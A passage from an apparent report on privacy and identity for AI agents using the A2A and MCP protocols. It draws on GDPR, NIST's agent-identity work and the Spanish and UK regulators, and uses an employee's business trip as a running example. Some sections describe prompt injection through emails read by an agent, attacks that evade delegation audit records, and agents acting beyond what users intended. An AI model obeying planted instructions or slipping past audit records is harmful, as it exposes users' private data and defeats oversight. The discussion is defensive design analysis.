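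Later recipients are a harder problem because the Agent Card has no standard field for the airline's contractors or the countries where they keep data. Opacity is a weak reason for this omission, since the airline could name the assistance company without revealing anything about its model or prices. The specification only says that agents need not share their internal workings, and does not forbid them to disclose more.

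A2A's extensions could carry this information, along with the purpose of a request or a limit on how long to keep the data. But if the assistant asks for an extension that the remote agent doesn't support, the agent SHOULD ignore the extension and carry on, unless the agent's card makes it compulsory. The assistant would therefore have to check the card for support before sending anything, and be prepared to use another airline.

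Sending less data avoids some of these problems. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck and colleagues, 2025) uses a holiday booking to argue for seven additions to A2A, including explicit consent, narrower scopes and short-lived tokens. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes these proposals as largely conceptual. The additions would limit what reaches the airline's agent, but nobody can tell from a narrower scope where the data go afterwards.

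### Binding a processor by contract

The airline is probably a separate controller, not the firm's processor. Regulators have begun to explain how to assign these roles. If the assistant instead sends Ines's receipts to an expenses agent that another company runs on the firm's instructions, that company is a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract with it. The contract must cover, among other things, confidentiality, security and what happens to the data when the service ends. The company may not bring in another processor without the firm's written authorisation.

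A2A can connect the assistant to the expenses agent in seconds, even if the firm has no such contract with that agent's operator. Google's guidance for companies leaves GDPR compliance and the protection of stored data to implementers. The login shows only that the assistant may use the expenses agent, not that the firm has agreed terms with its operator. The firm should therefore let the assistant delegate this kind of work only to agents on a list of approved processors.

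The contract can also provide for oversight of an opaque agent. A processor must give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and must allow audits. The expenses company can therefore keep its agent closed to the assistant while showing an auditor its list of subcontractors and its access logs. This is practical for a supplier the firm uses every month, but much less so for an agent the assistant has just found and will use once, even though finding new agents as needed is one of A2A's stated goals.

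### Making sure that data are deleted

A2A has no operation for deleting a task, its messages or its results. The only delete operation removes the settings for sending updates to a web address. A client can cancel a task to ask the agent to stop working, but A2A does not require the agent to erase anything when this happens. Agents MAY set rules for when contexts expire and SHOULD document them, so the remote company decides whether there is a time limit and how long it is.

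The specification encourages agents to use the shared context when they answer later requests. If the assistant keeps one context for all of Ines's travel, the airline's agent could use her request for a kosher meal months later, on a trip where she never mentioned it. The assistant can reduce this risk by starting a new context for each trip, but the old context may still exist.

The assistant can't confirm deletion through the protocol either. If it asks for an old task and gets a "not found" error, the airline may have deleted the task or may no longer allow the assistant to see it. Servers SHOULD NOT reveal which, because strangers could then learn that a task exists. This is a good security rule, but it means the error can't prove erasure.

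The firm also cannot rely on the remote agent for a record of what the firm sent, because each agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history. Large companies must be able to trace the entire history of their agents' interactions for compliance and audits, according to a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. The firm should therefore keep its own log, but a complete copy of every message would be one more store of personal data to protect and eventually delete. For most purposes, the log only needs to record which agent received what categories of data, when, and for which trip.

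With that log, the firm knows whom to ask for deletion. It still has to send the request outside A2A and get written confirmation. The airline can confirm that the assistance company has deleted its copy only if the airline has kept track of its own hand-offs.

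## NIST's design tenets for agent identity

A firm's log covers only its side of each exchange. The mail provider and the airline keep logs too, but these help an investigator only if they show whether the assistant or Ines acted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, argued for much of 2026 that an agent needs its own identity.

### What goes missing when an agent borrows a login

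If Ines had skipped the OAuth exchange and typed her mail password into the assistant, it would have all of her access, and its requests would look like hers. If a customer's confidential drawing later turned up at a competitor, the log might list Ines as the sender, and she would struggle to prove that the assistant had forwarded it.

In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described handing credentials to agents as a common pattern but gave no figures. The article's main concern is accountability, particularly non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. NIST considers this especially important for payments and sharing health information.

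NIST wants each agent to have a unique identifier and its own credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates it. Without that link to an operator, the mail provider could block a misbehaving agent but wouldn't know whom to hold responsible.

OAuth already does part of this, because the provider can distinguish a request made by the assistant's software from Ines's own login. But the identifier in MCP's client metadata document belongs to the software, not to a particular agent. If Ines runs one agent for travel and another for expenses in the same application, both may appear under the same identifier.

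### From a request for comments to the tenets

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agent systems in January 2026. On 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would belong to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies on practical security problems.

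This concept paper consists mostly of questions. NIST wanted to know how agents differ from other software, which details an agent's identity should include, and what support respondents were seeing for MCP. The starting premise is that agents should be identifiable entities and not "anonymous automation running under shared credentials", as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* puts it.

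According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the proposed project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. For Ines's trip, this means the project would help her firm manage its own assistant but may not help an airline decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar assistant.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk. NIST used public comments on the paper for its August article, in which it promised a follow-up on the principles "necessary for durable agentic design". Booth (2026) and three colleagues published that follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on 27 October. The summary of Galluzzo's talk, scheduled for 10 November, still described the demonstration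 project as "planned".

The tenets have no legal force of their own. NIST published them on its blog, and it issues standards and guidance but does not regulate private companies. Attribit ID, a site that compares agent governance frameworks, says the February concept paper has no compliance force either. A customer could still write the tenets into a contract. They might also matter indirectly in Europe, where a controller must take account of the state of the art. If a regulator found that a firm had given employees' passwords to its agents, it could reasonably point out that OAuth had offered an alternative for years.

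### Five practices and what could replace them

The August article is organised around bad practices rather than tenets. It covers five shortcuts that organisations take with agents and names standards or other measures that could replace them.

| Practice | What goes wrong | What NIST points to |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent a person's login | Nobody can tell who acted | A separate identity for each agent, using SPIFFE and OAuth |
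| Using long-lived keys and tokens | Anyone who obtains the key can use it | Short-lived tokens for one named service, and DPoP |
| Granting broad permissions | The agent reaches data and tools its task doesn't need | Rich Authorization Requests, Transaction Tokens, AuthZEN |
| Running an agent in the user's own computer account | The agent acts as the user, with all of the user's privileges | A sandbox, or a hardened "harness" of software around the model |
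| Asking the user to approve everything | The user clicks without reading | Plans that the user approves in advance |

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program a signed credential that other programs can check. It suits a company that controls the machines its agents run on. Identifying consumers' agents is harder, because a shop doesn't control a customer's agent and may not be able to distinguish it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST also recognises that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

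DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) protects against the use of stolen tokens. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. With DPoP, the authorization server ties the token to a secret key held by the client, and the client signs every request with that key. A stolen token is then useless without the key. MCP's maintainers plan to add this protection.

Rich Authorization Requests replace a short label such as "files:read" with a structured description of the action the client is requesting. The assistant could request permission to buy one seat from Porto to Hamburg, on a given date, for at most 400 euros. This works well for a purchase but is less helpful for the mailbox, because the assistant can't specify which message it needs until it has searched the mail.

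Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the context of a permission from one service to the next. NIST describes them as a way to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on. But according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the IETF draft that adapts them for agents has no rules for reducing authority, so a later service gets the same authority as the one that called it. The two accounts are compatible if NIST was describing an aim. Either way, adopting the draft may not reduce the authority that agents pass on.

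AuthZEN gives services a common way to query a separate policy system about whether to allow an action. Ines's firm could then change a rule, such as a ban on bookings over 400 euros, in one place instead of in every tool.

NIST offers no standard for human approval. It compares an agent that requests approval too often to attackers who flood someone with login prompts until they approve one, and suggests letting users approve a "flight plan" before the agent starts. It also warns that elicitation, MCP's term for requesting user input during a task, could be used to collect a password. The agent would then be impersonating its user again. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

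Several readers who commented on NIST's article thought that identity was the easier part of the problem. One noted that an agent can depart from what the user intended even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. They are right, and none of the standards in the table would stop an assistant with legitimate access to Ines's mail from misunderstanding her request. But a separate identity for the assistant would let her firm establish afterwards that it made the mistake, and narrower permissions would limit the damage.

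### Drafts at the IETF

NIST argues that existing standards are the foundation for agent identity, and several drafts at the IETF try to build on them. Prakash reviews five, each of which covers part of the problem:

- The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines SPIFFE, OAuth and related work into one model. Prakash complains that its authorization section read "TODO Security", but this was in early 2026, and the July version does set rules for credentials.
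- Ni and Liu's draft attaches a credential that binds the agent's identity to its owner's. The mail provider could use it to check both the assistant and the firm behind it, but the draft does not cover longer delegation chains.
- Goswami's Agentic JWT adds details about the agent to a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed statements. Nobody can change a JWT after its issuer has signed it, so an agent that wants to pass on less authority needs a new token, which breaks the cryptographic link to the old one.
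- Transaction Tokens for Agents adds two fields, one for the agent that is acting and one for the person or system it acts for. These travel between services in one trust domain, such as a single company's network, but not from Ines's firm to the airline.
- A draft on SCIM, a standard for managing accounts, covers how organisations create and remove agents' accounts. It doesn't govern what the agents do in between.

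Some of the technology beneath these drafts is much more mature, with SPIFFE in production at Uber, Stripe and Netflix.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's own proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), would carry a record of the whole delegation chain with the request. This is the link that A2A lacks, since it checks identity separately at each hop. For a single call, AIP uses an ordinary signed token. For a chain, it uses a token to which each agent adds a signed block. With Ines's flight, it would work like this:

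1. Her firm signs the first block. This names the firm and sets out what the assistant may do, how much it may spend, how many times agents may pass the task on, and when the authority expires.
2. The assistant adds a block that delegates the booking to the airline's agent. The block can narrow the permissions, and must state the purpose of the delegation.
3. The airline's agent adds a block for the company that provides wheelchair assistance, perhaps with no permission to spend anything.
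4. When the work is done, the assistance company's agent may add a block that records the outcome and the cost.

Each recipient verifies the chain with the signers' public keys and rejects it if any block grants more permissions than the one before. The recipient doesn't have to contact a central authorization server, which matters between organisations because an airline and an engineering firm are unlikely to share one.

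A recipient can get the keys from an identity document on the signer's web domain. The document is signed with the signer's own key, which Prakash says reveals tampering even if an intruder controls the domain. That is true if the recipient already knows the key, but a recipient dealing with the signer for the first time could not tell if somebody had replaced both the document and the key in it. Signed Agent Cards have the same weakness.

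The tests suggest that AIP would not slow agents down noticeably. Checking a single-call token took 0.049 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.189 in another. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so five would add less than two kilobytes. In a trial with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time of about 2.7 seconds.

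AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a test that covered six categories. Only the chained form of the token caught attacks in two categories, exceeding the permitted number of hand-offs and evading the audit record. The test is good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but weaker evidence of security in general, because an attacker might try something outside the six categories.

Prakash has written working versions in Python and Rust that other developers can use as a reference. But a delegation chain works only if every company in it takes part. If the airline's agent emails the assistance company instead of passing on the token, the record stops at the airline.

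The case for AIP relies partly on an exaggeration. Prakash writes that a scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers found that all of them lacked authentication. But Knostic, which ran the scan, checked only a small share of the servers by hand, and Zhou and colleagues found in a larger count that most servers did authenticate callers. The comparison with rival approaches also needs some caution, because Prakash chose the seven criteria that only AIP meets in full.

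Even so, Prakash acknowledges that OAuth is simpler when one client calls one server, and that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for programs that stay in one company's data centre. This narrows the disagreement with NIST considerably, because NIST's project concerns agents inside an organisation, where existing standards are strongest, while AIP is for chains that may leave it. Hushmesh, one of the companies that commented on NIST's article, does want a new foundation instead of an extension of current systems. It argues that each organisation in a chain adds hidden dependencies that the next one has to trust. Hushmesh is developing such a foundation, so it has a stake in the answer.

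### Accountability and the risk of tracking

People who call for agents to have identities usually cite accountability. SpruceID, a digital identity company, told NIST that agents need their own identities so that their actions can be traced to a responsible party. Governments have the same concern about agents in their own systems. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that the US government has no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

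In a comment on NIST's article, another company, xChk, said that agents should be licensed exactly like cars. The analogy is good, but it also shows the privacy risk. A number plate lets the police find a driver who leaves the scene of an accident, but it also lets anyone with enough cameras follow a driver who has done nothing wrong.

An agent's identifier could be used in the same way. If Ines's assistant showed the same identifier to a hotel site, a newspaper and a pharmacy, they could compare records and recognise one customer, even if none of them knew her name. The GDPR lists online identifiers among the things that can identify a person, so a persistent identifier for one person's agent may well be personal data. The risk grows as the agent is tied more closely to its user. Atsign, which also commented on NIST's article, names each agent under the person or role it works for, so that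 a log shows "Alice's agent acted on Alice's authority". This is very useful to auditors, but it also reveals to anyone else who can read the log that the agent was acting for Alice.

One response is to make identities temporary. NIST raised this possibility in its concept paper when it asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or ephemeral, according to Hogan Lovells. The assistant could use a new identifier for each trip while the firm kept a private list of which identifier belonged to whom. An investigator could get the name from the firm, but the hotel site couldn't connect one trip with the next. The drawback is that the site couldn't recognise an agent that had caused trouble before, so it would have to rely on the firm's reputation.

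NIST recommends temporary credentials, which are different from temporary identities. A token that expires after ten minutes limits how long a thief can use it, but it doesn't prevent tracking if the next token contains the same identifier.

AIP supports both permanent and temporary identities. A long-lived agent can use a name under its owner's web domain, and a helper created for one task can use a fresh key as its name. But the first block of the chain names whoever started it. If that is Ines's firm, the block doesn't reveal which employee was involved. If Ines signs the block herself with a permanent identity, she is identifiable even when agents later in the chain use temporary names.

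How much this matters depends on the task. The airline needs Ines's name and date of birth to let her fly, so identifying her agent reveals little more about her, and a payment needs a clear record anyway. But she can search for hotels in a browser without giving her name. If a hotel site required a traceable agent for every search, it would learn more about her than it does now, and accountability would improve much less than for flights or payments. A2A allows separate login requirements for each skill, so a company could treat searches differently from bookings and payments.

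The record's contents need as much care as the identifier. AIP's required statement of purpose is useful for data protection, because neither MCP's scopes nor A2A's standard messages include one. The airline could learn from it that Ines's firm shared her details only for this booking. But agents add to the chain without removing earlier blocks, so every later recipient of the token would also receive any mention of the wheelchair in the statement.

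## What the Spanish and British privacy regulators ask of agents

A separate identity shows Ines's firm which agent opened her mail, but not whether the agent should have. Two privacy regulators took up that question early in 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents on 8 January, according to Mondaq. Spain's AEPD followed with 71 pages of guidance, which A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) dates to 18 February.

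The Spanish guidance is the more practical of the two. It covers organisations that use agents to process personal data, but not private use at home or the training of language models. The technology is changing quickly, so the AEPD calls the text an introductory study and doesn't claim that its lists are complete.

### An agent, an office assistant or a travel agency

The AEPD warns that the word "agentic" can create a "technological fog" around ordinary activities. Its example is a business trip much like Ines's. An agent finds the trip in an employee's diary, checks exchange rates and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee a plan. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same job with the same data. The AEPD suggests that an organisation first work out what the law would require of the assistant or agency, and then look at what the agent changes.

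This method is useful because the answers for the older arrangements are well known. If a secretary may read Ines's diary to book her flight, an agent may read it for the same purpose, and the firm needs no new legal basis as long as the processing stays the same. Using an agent may even reduce the data processed, since travel sites might no longer be able to profile her through cookies.

Using an agent often changes the processing, though. Unlike a secretary, an agent may send every email to an outside company that runs a language model, or keep a searchable copy of everything it has read. The AEPD lists several changes to look for, including more organisations handling the data, data about more people, copies kept in more places, new purposes and more processing of data about the employees who use the agent. Whether these changes happen depends on how the firm sets up the agent.

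### Who is a controller and who is a processor

An agent that runs entirely on the firm's own machines raises no new questions about roles. But most agents call outside services, and the AEPD assigns roles based on what passes between the agent and each service.

| What happens | Example from Ines's trip | Role of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets non-personal information, and the service can't link the query to a user | The weather in Hamburg | None |
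| The agent sends non-personal text, and the service links it to a user to keep the context | A translation service that remembers Ines's earlier requests | Processor |
| The agent sends personal data to a service that does part of the work | A language model that summarises the customer's email | Processor |
| The agent gets personal data from another organisation's records | A public register of company directors | Separate controller |
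| The agent passes personal data to another organisation | The airline | Whatever it would be without an agent |
| Another company provides the whole agent as a service | The supplier of the firm's assistant | Processor |

For the airline's row, the AEPD gives the example of a clinic whose agent sends treatment details to an insurer. The clinic and the insurer are both controllers, just as they would be if a clerk had sent the details. The protocol doesn't determine whether a recipient is a controller or a processor, so an agent can connect to either kind through A2A or MCP.

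The travel company remains a difficult case. The AEPD has a similar example, in which a car rental agency gives the agent an employee's billing details. The English translation doesn't help much, because it contrasts the agency with a public register and then gives both the same role. Ines's firm would have to rely on the general test of who decides why and how to use the data.

Roles can also change when a service uses the data for its own purposes, such as security or retraining a language model. Some services try to form their own relationship with the user, for instance by asking for consent. The AEPD accepts that both can be lawful, but the user must know whom they are dealing with, and an agent must not give consent automatically without some control. Otherwise, the assistant could accept a hotel site's terms on Ines's behalf just to get past the page.

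One of the AEPD's remedies is to replace the user's identity with a one-time token. The service then can't build a profile of the user, and any consent the agent gives should have no effect on her. This suits searching for a hotel but not booking a flight, and the same is true of giving the agent a temporary identity.

The controller must map the data flows and identify the role of every outside party. In practice, a firm that follows the AEPD's guidance would let an assistant send personal data only to organisations the firm has already assessed, although the AEPD does not forbid the assistant from finding new agents as it works.

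### Telling people where their data go

If using an agent adds recipients, the firm must tell people who the recipients are. The AEPD's wording is stricter than the GDPR's, which lets a controller name categories of recipients instead. The firm must also give the storage period or explain how it decides on one. If it wants to use existing data for a new purpose, it must tell people beforehand.

These duties cover both the agent's users and the people whose data it handles. When the assistant sends the customer's email to an outside language model, the firm therefore has to inform the customer as well as Ines. The principles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are narrower. They bar hosts from sending data elsewhere "without user consent", and the user here is Ines, so an assistant could follow them and still leave the customer uninformed.

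The firm must also update its record of processing activities, which the GDPR requires most organisations to keep. The record describes kinds of processing, such as booking business travel, not individual messages. Introducing an agent may change the entries for categories of data, recipients, transfers abroad, storage periods and security. If the agent would send data outside the EU without the safeguards the GDPR requires, the AEPD tells the firm to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another.

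The AEPD notes that the GDPR sets a minimum for this record but no maximum. It recommends linking the record to the catalogue of processes that many organisations keep for quality control. For Ines's firm, this could mean listing the assistant's tool servers beside the travel entry, so that anyone who adds a server also has to check whether the privacy notice is still accurate.

### The guest list

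To illustrate data minimisation, the AEPD imagines an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could do this in three ways:

- Download the list and search it. The organisation then processes data about every guest.
- Ask the organiser whether this employee is on the list. The organisation learns one fact about one person.
- Use a zero-knowledge method, a cryptographic technique that proves an answer without revealing the data behind it. The check need not expose anybody's details.

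The AEPD deliberately does not specify whether a person or an agent does the checking, since the amount of data depends on the design and the instructions. But an agent makes the wasteful method more tempting, because it can download two thousand names in a moment, whereas a clerk would find reading them tedious. The agent may also store the names in its memory.

The choice also depends on what the organiser offers. If its tool server has only one function, which returns the full list, the agent can't ask the narrower question. The employee's organisation could use its own software to fetch the list and pass only a yes or no to the language model. This keeps the other guests' names away from the model, but the organisation still receives them, which only the organiser can prevent.

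Data minimisation applies to each step as well as to the whole task. When an agent answers an email, the step that corrects the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. The AEPD suggests filtering data as they move between steps, perhaps with a small language model that looks for unnecessary details. Such a filter can miss some of them, so it is safer never to give a step data it doesn't need, where the design allows it.

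### What an agent may remember

A language model has no memory of its own, so developers add one. The AEPD distinguishes working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, from the logs, which people use to manage the agent. It then sorts working memory by how widely the agent should be able to use it:

- **For the whole organisation:** the firm's travel policy.
- **For one kind of processing:** the hotels it has approved for business trips.
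- **For one case:** the dates of the Hamburg meeting.
- **For one user:** Ines's preference for an aisle seat.

A developer can put all of this in one store and let the agent retrieve what seems relevant, or divide the store by processing activity, case and user. With a single store, the assistant might retrieve Ines's request for a kosher meal while preparing a report on travel costs. The AEPD gives the example of a user supplying a password for one purpose and the agent later finding it when another task requires one.

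Undivided memory can also expose data to outsiders. In another of the AEPD's examples, a customer service agent stores past complaints to improve its answers. A customer might piece together another person's details from several answers that each look harmless. Before deciding how to protect the stored complaints, the firm should ask whether the agent needs personal data from past customers at all. A note that a certain ticket machine often rejects cards is probably just as useful without the name of the person who complained.

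The AEPD wants separate storage periods for different categories of data, and the option to switch persistent memory off, even for a single risky step. In a footnote, it adds that telling the agent in a prompt to disregard stored data is not the same as switching memory off, because the data would still be there and the agent might use them anyway.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers little of this. Its non-binding guidance suggests that a server holding data between calls, such as a shopping basket, should state in the tool's description when the data expires, so that the language model can use this information. Ines's firm could copy the period into its own records, but neither the description nor the protocol guarantees that the server deletes anything.

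### Access, erasure and the problem of logs

People keep their GDPR rights, including access, correction and erasure, when an organisation introduces an agent. The AEPD expects the organisation to design the agent's memory and logs so that it can answer requests to exercise these rights. The logs may contain data about the agent's users, the people it deals with and others who should never have been involved. Outside services may hold further copies in their own logs and memories.

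If the customer in Hamburg asked the firm to erase his data, deleting his email might not be enough, because the agent could have stored a summary of it. The AEPD recommends making the agent's memory searchable by staff and keeping records that trace each piece of data from its source through every later use. Without those records, the firm would have to guess which summaries came from which messages.

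Logs help a firm find errors and prove what happened, but they can also become a means of surveilling employees. A language model that serves several departments is particularly risky because its log could combine information about travel, sickness and disciplinary matters. The AEPD proposes a "no log" policy for shared components. The model's log records the source and type of each request, and each department keeps any necessary content in a separate log with its own rules.

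The AEPD also suggests keeping enough information to repeat a decision, including the inputs, the data exchanged between steps and the settings that control randomness. This conflicts with its advice to store little. Replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates only partly resolves the conflict, because a record without the original data may not be enough to repeat the decision. A firm could reasonably keep full records for decisions about people and much less for a hotel search.

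### The Rule of 2

To help organisations rule out the most dangerous designs, the AEPD adopts a security principle known as the Rule of 2. It dates from 2021, when it concerned web browsers, and several authors have since adapted it to agents. An agent must not have all three of the following at once:

- input that the organisation doesn't control
- access to sensitive information
- the ability to act without human supervision.

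The AEPD illustrates the rule with the example of an agent that answers email automatically. Anyone can write to it, so a message may contain an attack. The agent can read sensitive information on the user's systems, and it can send replies, alter its long-term memory or copy information elsewhere in the organisation. An attacker's message could influence what the agent does with private data before anybody notices. The AEPD concludes that an organisation should not allow this configuration.

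Removing one of the three makes the agent manageable "in the best-case scenario". If the agent reads uncontrolled messages and sensitive data, a person must supervise any action. It could draft replies for Ines to send. If it handles sensitive data and acts alone, the integrity and security of the information it works with must be guaranteed. It might answer messages from the firm's own booking system, but not from strangers. An agent that reads strangers' messages and acts alone must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

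Read literally, that last condition would forbid nearly every automatic reply to the public, because even a standard acknowledgement has to go to an address, and an email address is usually personal data. The AEPD probably means personal data beyond what the sender has just supplied, but it does not say so in the guidance.

Ines's assistant would break the rule if it read the customer's email, had access to her payment details and booked the trip by itself. Her firm could make the assistant ask before paying. Alternatively, one program could read the email and pass only a date and a city, in a fixed format, to a second program that books the trip. A dishonest email could then cause a booking for the wrong day, but it couldn't give the booking program new instructions. This second design still allows some uncontrolled input, but very little.

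The combination in the AEPD's rule closely resembles the one that worries the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because it could lead to theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The AEPD's rule is broader because it also covers actions that never leave the organisation, such as deleting a file or altering the agent's memory. MCP's maintainers describe how a host could enforce such a rule. Once a tool has brought in outside text, the host treats the whole session as tainted and requires approval for more actions. The host has to do this because labels on tools cannot make the model ignore a malicious instruction.

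Memory and delegation both make the rule harder to apply. If the agent saved part of a stranger's email last week, today's session may contain untrusted text even though no new email has arrived. With delegation, one agent might read the email, a second hold the customer records and a third send messages. The chain then breaks the rule even though each agent complies with it. This is the adversarial composition that Yao and colleagues describe, and a firm can detect it only by applying the rule to everything the agents can do together.

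### What the Rule of 2 leaves out

The AEPD calls the Rule of 2 a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity. An agent can satisfy it and still break data protection law. For example, the firm's assistant might read only trusted personnel files and automatically send each traveller's full file to the travel company. This satisfies the rule because the assistant receives no uncontrolled input, and the connection may be secure. But the travel company also receives Ines's salary and sick leave records when it needs only her name and two dates.

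Data accuracy matters too, because an agent that relies on old, incomplete or biased information from the firm's own systems may treat someone unfairly even without an attack. The AEPD also points to the special limits on automated decisions, including those that use special category data or affect children. Security controls are designed to prevent misuse of the agent, so they tend to overlook harm from an agent that works as intended.

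For this reason, the AEPD tells organisations to assess the risks of the whole processing operation, of which the agent is only one part. The same agent might be low-risk when it summarises industry events and high-risk when it handles health insurance claims. Using an agent doesn't automatically require a formal data protection impact assessment, but an organisation that has already done an assessment should review it.

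### From the guidance to the protocols

The guidance's chapter on measures is about 18 pages long. The AEPD asks organisations to choose measures that demonstrably help, and warns against piling them up as "security theatre". Six of the measures can easily be turned into software requirements. In the table below, the MCP column follows the July 2026 specification and the A2A column follows version 1.0.

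| Design requirement | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| **Service whitelist:** the agent can use only services approved for this kind of processing | **Optional.** An extension lets an employer choose the servers | **Silent.** Clients decide which agents to contact, and there is no standard registry |
| **Separated memory:** data from one case or purpose stay out of another | **Silent** on the agent's memory. Advice on server-side references is not binding | **Optional.** Clients can open a new context for each case, but no specific rule says who may reuse one |
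| **Limits on tool parameters:** a tool accepts only the data it needs | **Partly supplied.** Tools must define their inputs and servers must check them, but builders choose how strict to be | **Silent.** Skills have free-text descriptions, not lists of permitted inputs |
| **Logs:** the firm can trace who used which data, when and why | **Optional.** A shared tracking number is a convention | **Optional.** Each agent decides which messages to keep |
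| **Reversible actions:** the firm can undo certain mistakes | **Silent** on undoing. An optional label warns of destructive tools | **Silent** on undoing. Clients can ask to cancel a running task |
| **Step limits:** the agent stops after a set number of steps or when something looks wrong | **Partly supplied.** Servers must limit how often callers use tools, but no limit covers a whole task | **Silent.** No limit applies to steps or hand-offs |

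Neither protocol fully supplies any of the six. MCP comes closest on parameters because they belong to a single call, which is what the protocol describes. The travel company's search tool could accept a city and two dates and reject everything else. But MCP also lets a tool accept any object, and a "notes" field can contain a medical history and still pass every format check. The AEPD also wants controls on the values and on what the tool returns. MCP lets a server define the format of its results too, and the client SHOULD check them against it.

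The firm's whitelist should identify each server by its address, because MCP does not guarantee that two servers have different names. The firm should also keep track of the tools at that address, because a server may change them at any time. For example, a server approved for searching hotels could later add a tool that cancels bookings. The AEPD recommends recording the version of each service and deciding when updates go into use. After an update, the firm can run a fixed set of test cases and compare the results with known correct answers, a practice the AEPD calls golden testing. A whitelist also blocks calls to services that the language model has made up.

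MCP's label for destructive tools does not reliably identify actions the firm cannot undo. The Model Context Protocol maintainers contrast destructive changes with additive ones, so sending an email counts as additive even though nobody can reliably take it back. The AEPD wants human approval before irreversible actions, and its examples are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. For deletion, the firm could also give the agent a tool that moves files to a recycle bin. Tools without a label sensibly count as destructive by default, but the maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they apply this.

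Step limits have to come mainly from the host, because MCP has had no sessions since July and a server can't assume that two calls belong to the same task. An agent stuck in a loop may be obvious from the host but look like 300 reasonable searches on the server. The AEPD recommends "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when it loops, drifts from its goal or starts collecting data on a large scale. In a delegation chain, each company can stop only its own agent, so the airline's agent could keep working after the assistant reaches its limit.

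The host is also the natural place to keep a log, because it handles every tool call the assistant makes. MCP Apps, a recent official extension, lets a server show the user an interactive page. The Model Context Protocol project says that actions begun there follow "the same audit and consent path" as ordinary tool calls, so the firm's log could include a room Ines booked by pressing a button. The firm would still have to add the reason for the booking, which the AEPD expects in a full trace and the protocol doesn't carry.

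Most of the guidance therefore applies to whoever builds or configures the host. A large company can write these controls itself or demand them from a supplier, but a small firm will probably have to accept the settings its assistant comes with. Germany's regulators want to correct this imbalance.

### What the UK report adds

The ICO's report is part of Tech Futures, a series on emerging technologies. According to the ICO's *Introduction*, reports in the series are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. The report is based on published material, interviews and scenarios for the next two to five years, and no agents were tested for it. Organisations can't treat it as a statement of what will satisfy the regulator, but they still have to obey the UK's version of the GDPR.

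One of the ICO's key findings is that the design and architecture of an agent system affect how data protection law applies and how people exercise their rights. For example, Ines's assistant could run on her firm's own computers and get only the date and place of the meeting from her mailbox. Alternatively, an outside company could run an assistant that uses a second company's language model and stores every message. Both designs serve the same purpose, but the second adds processors, contracts and recipients, perhaps transfers abroad, and more places to search when somebody asks for their data.

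The Spanish regulator's table of roles supports the same conclusion in more detail. Both regulators also say that organisations remain responsible for their agents. The ICO adds that agents are not legal entities, even if some organisations try to blame them for errors.

The two regulators differ more in how much they resolve. The ICO lists controller and processor roles among the new risks but doesn't work through them case by case. It also says it is unclear which technical measures will let future agents achieve their goals while processing data appropriately. The AEPD recommends dozens of measures that organisations can use now, but reports no tests of how well they work on agents.

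The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* reports that the people it consulted disagreed about how much data an agent should have access to. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see. Some suggested gradually giving an agent more access as it proved reliable, while others favoured wide access from the start because context helps an agent perform better. The ICO allows for different controls but rejects giving an agent data just because they might be useful later. It also warns against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. "Helping employees" would be too vague a purpose for Ines's assistant, while "booking business travel" is specific enough for the firm to judge which data the assistant needs.

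The ICO pays more attention to sensitive facts that an agent infers. Ines might never mention her religion, but an agent could infer it from her meals and the dates she avoids travel. The organisation should assess this possibility even if its purpose has nothing to do with religion. If the agent may make such inferences, the organisation needs a valid legal ground and must tell people. It could instead restrict what the agent can infer or use, which seems the better choice for booking flights.

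The UK report also covers personal assistants for consumers, which the Spanish guidance leaves out. Such an assistant might combine somebody's messages, calendar, bank accounts and household devices, including information about friends who never agreed to use it. The ICO sees a risk of surveillance and data breaches when so much data is held together, and attributes that risk to business models as well as the technology. It doubts that the public has the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help, so it expects suppliers to put good governance in place before selling one. That is closer to the German position on manufacturers than to the AEPD's focus on controllers, but the report creates no new duty.

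### Agents as privacy tools

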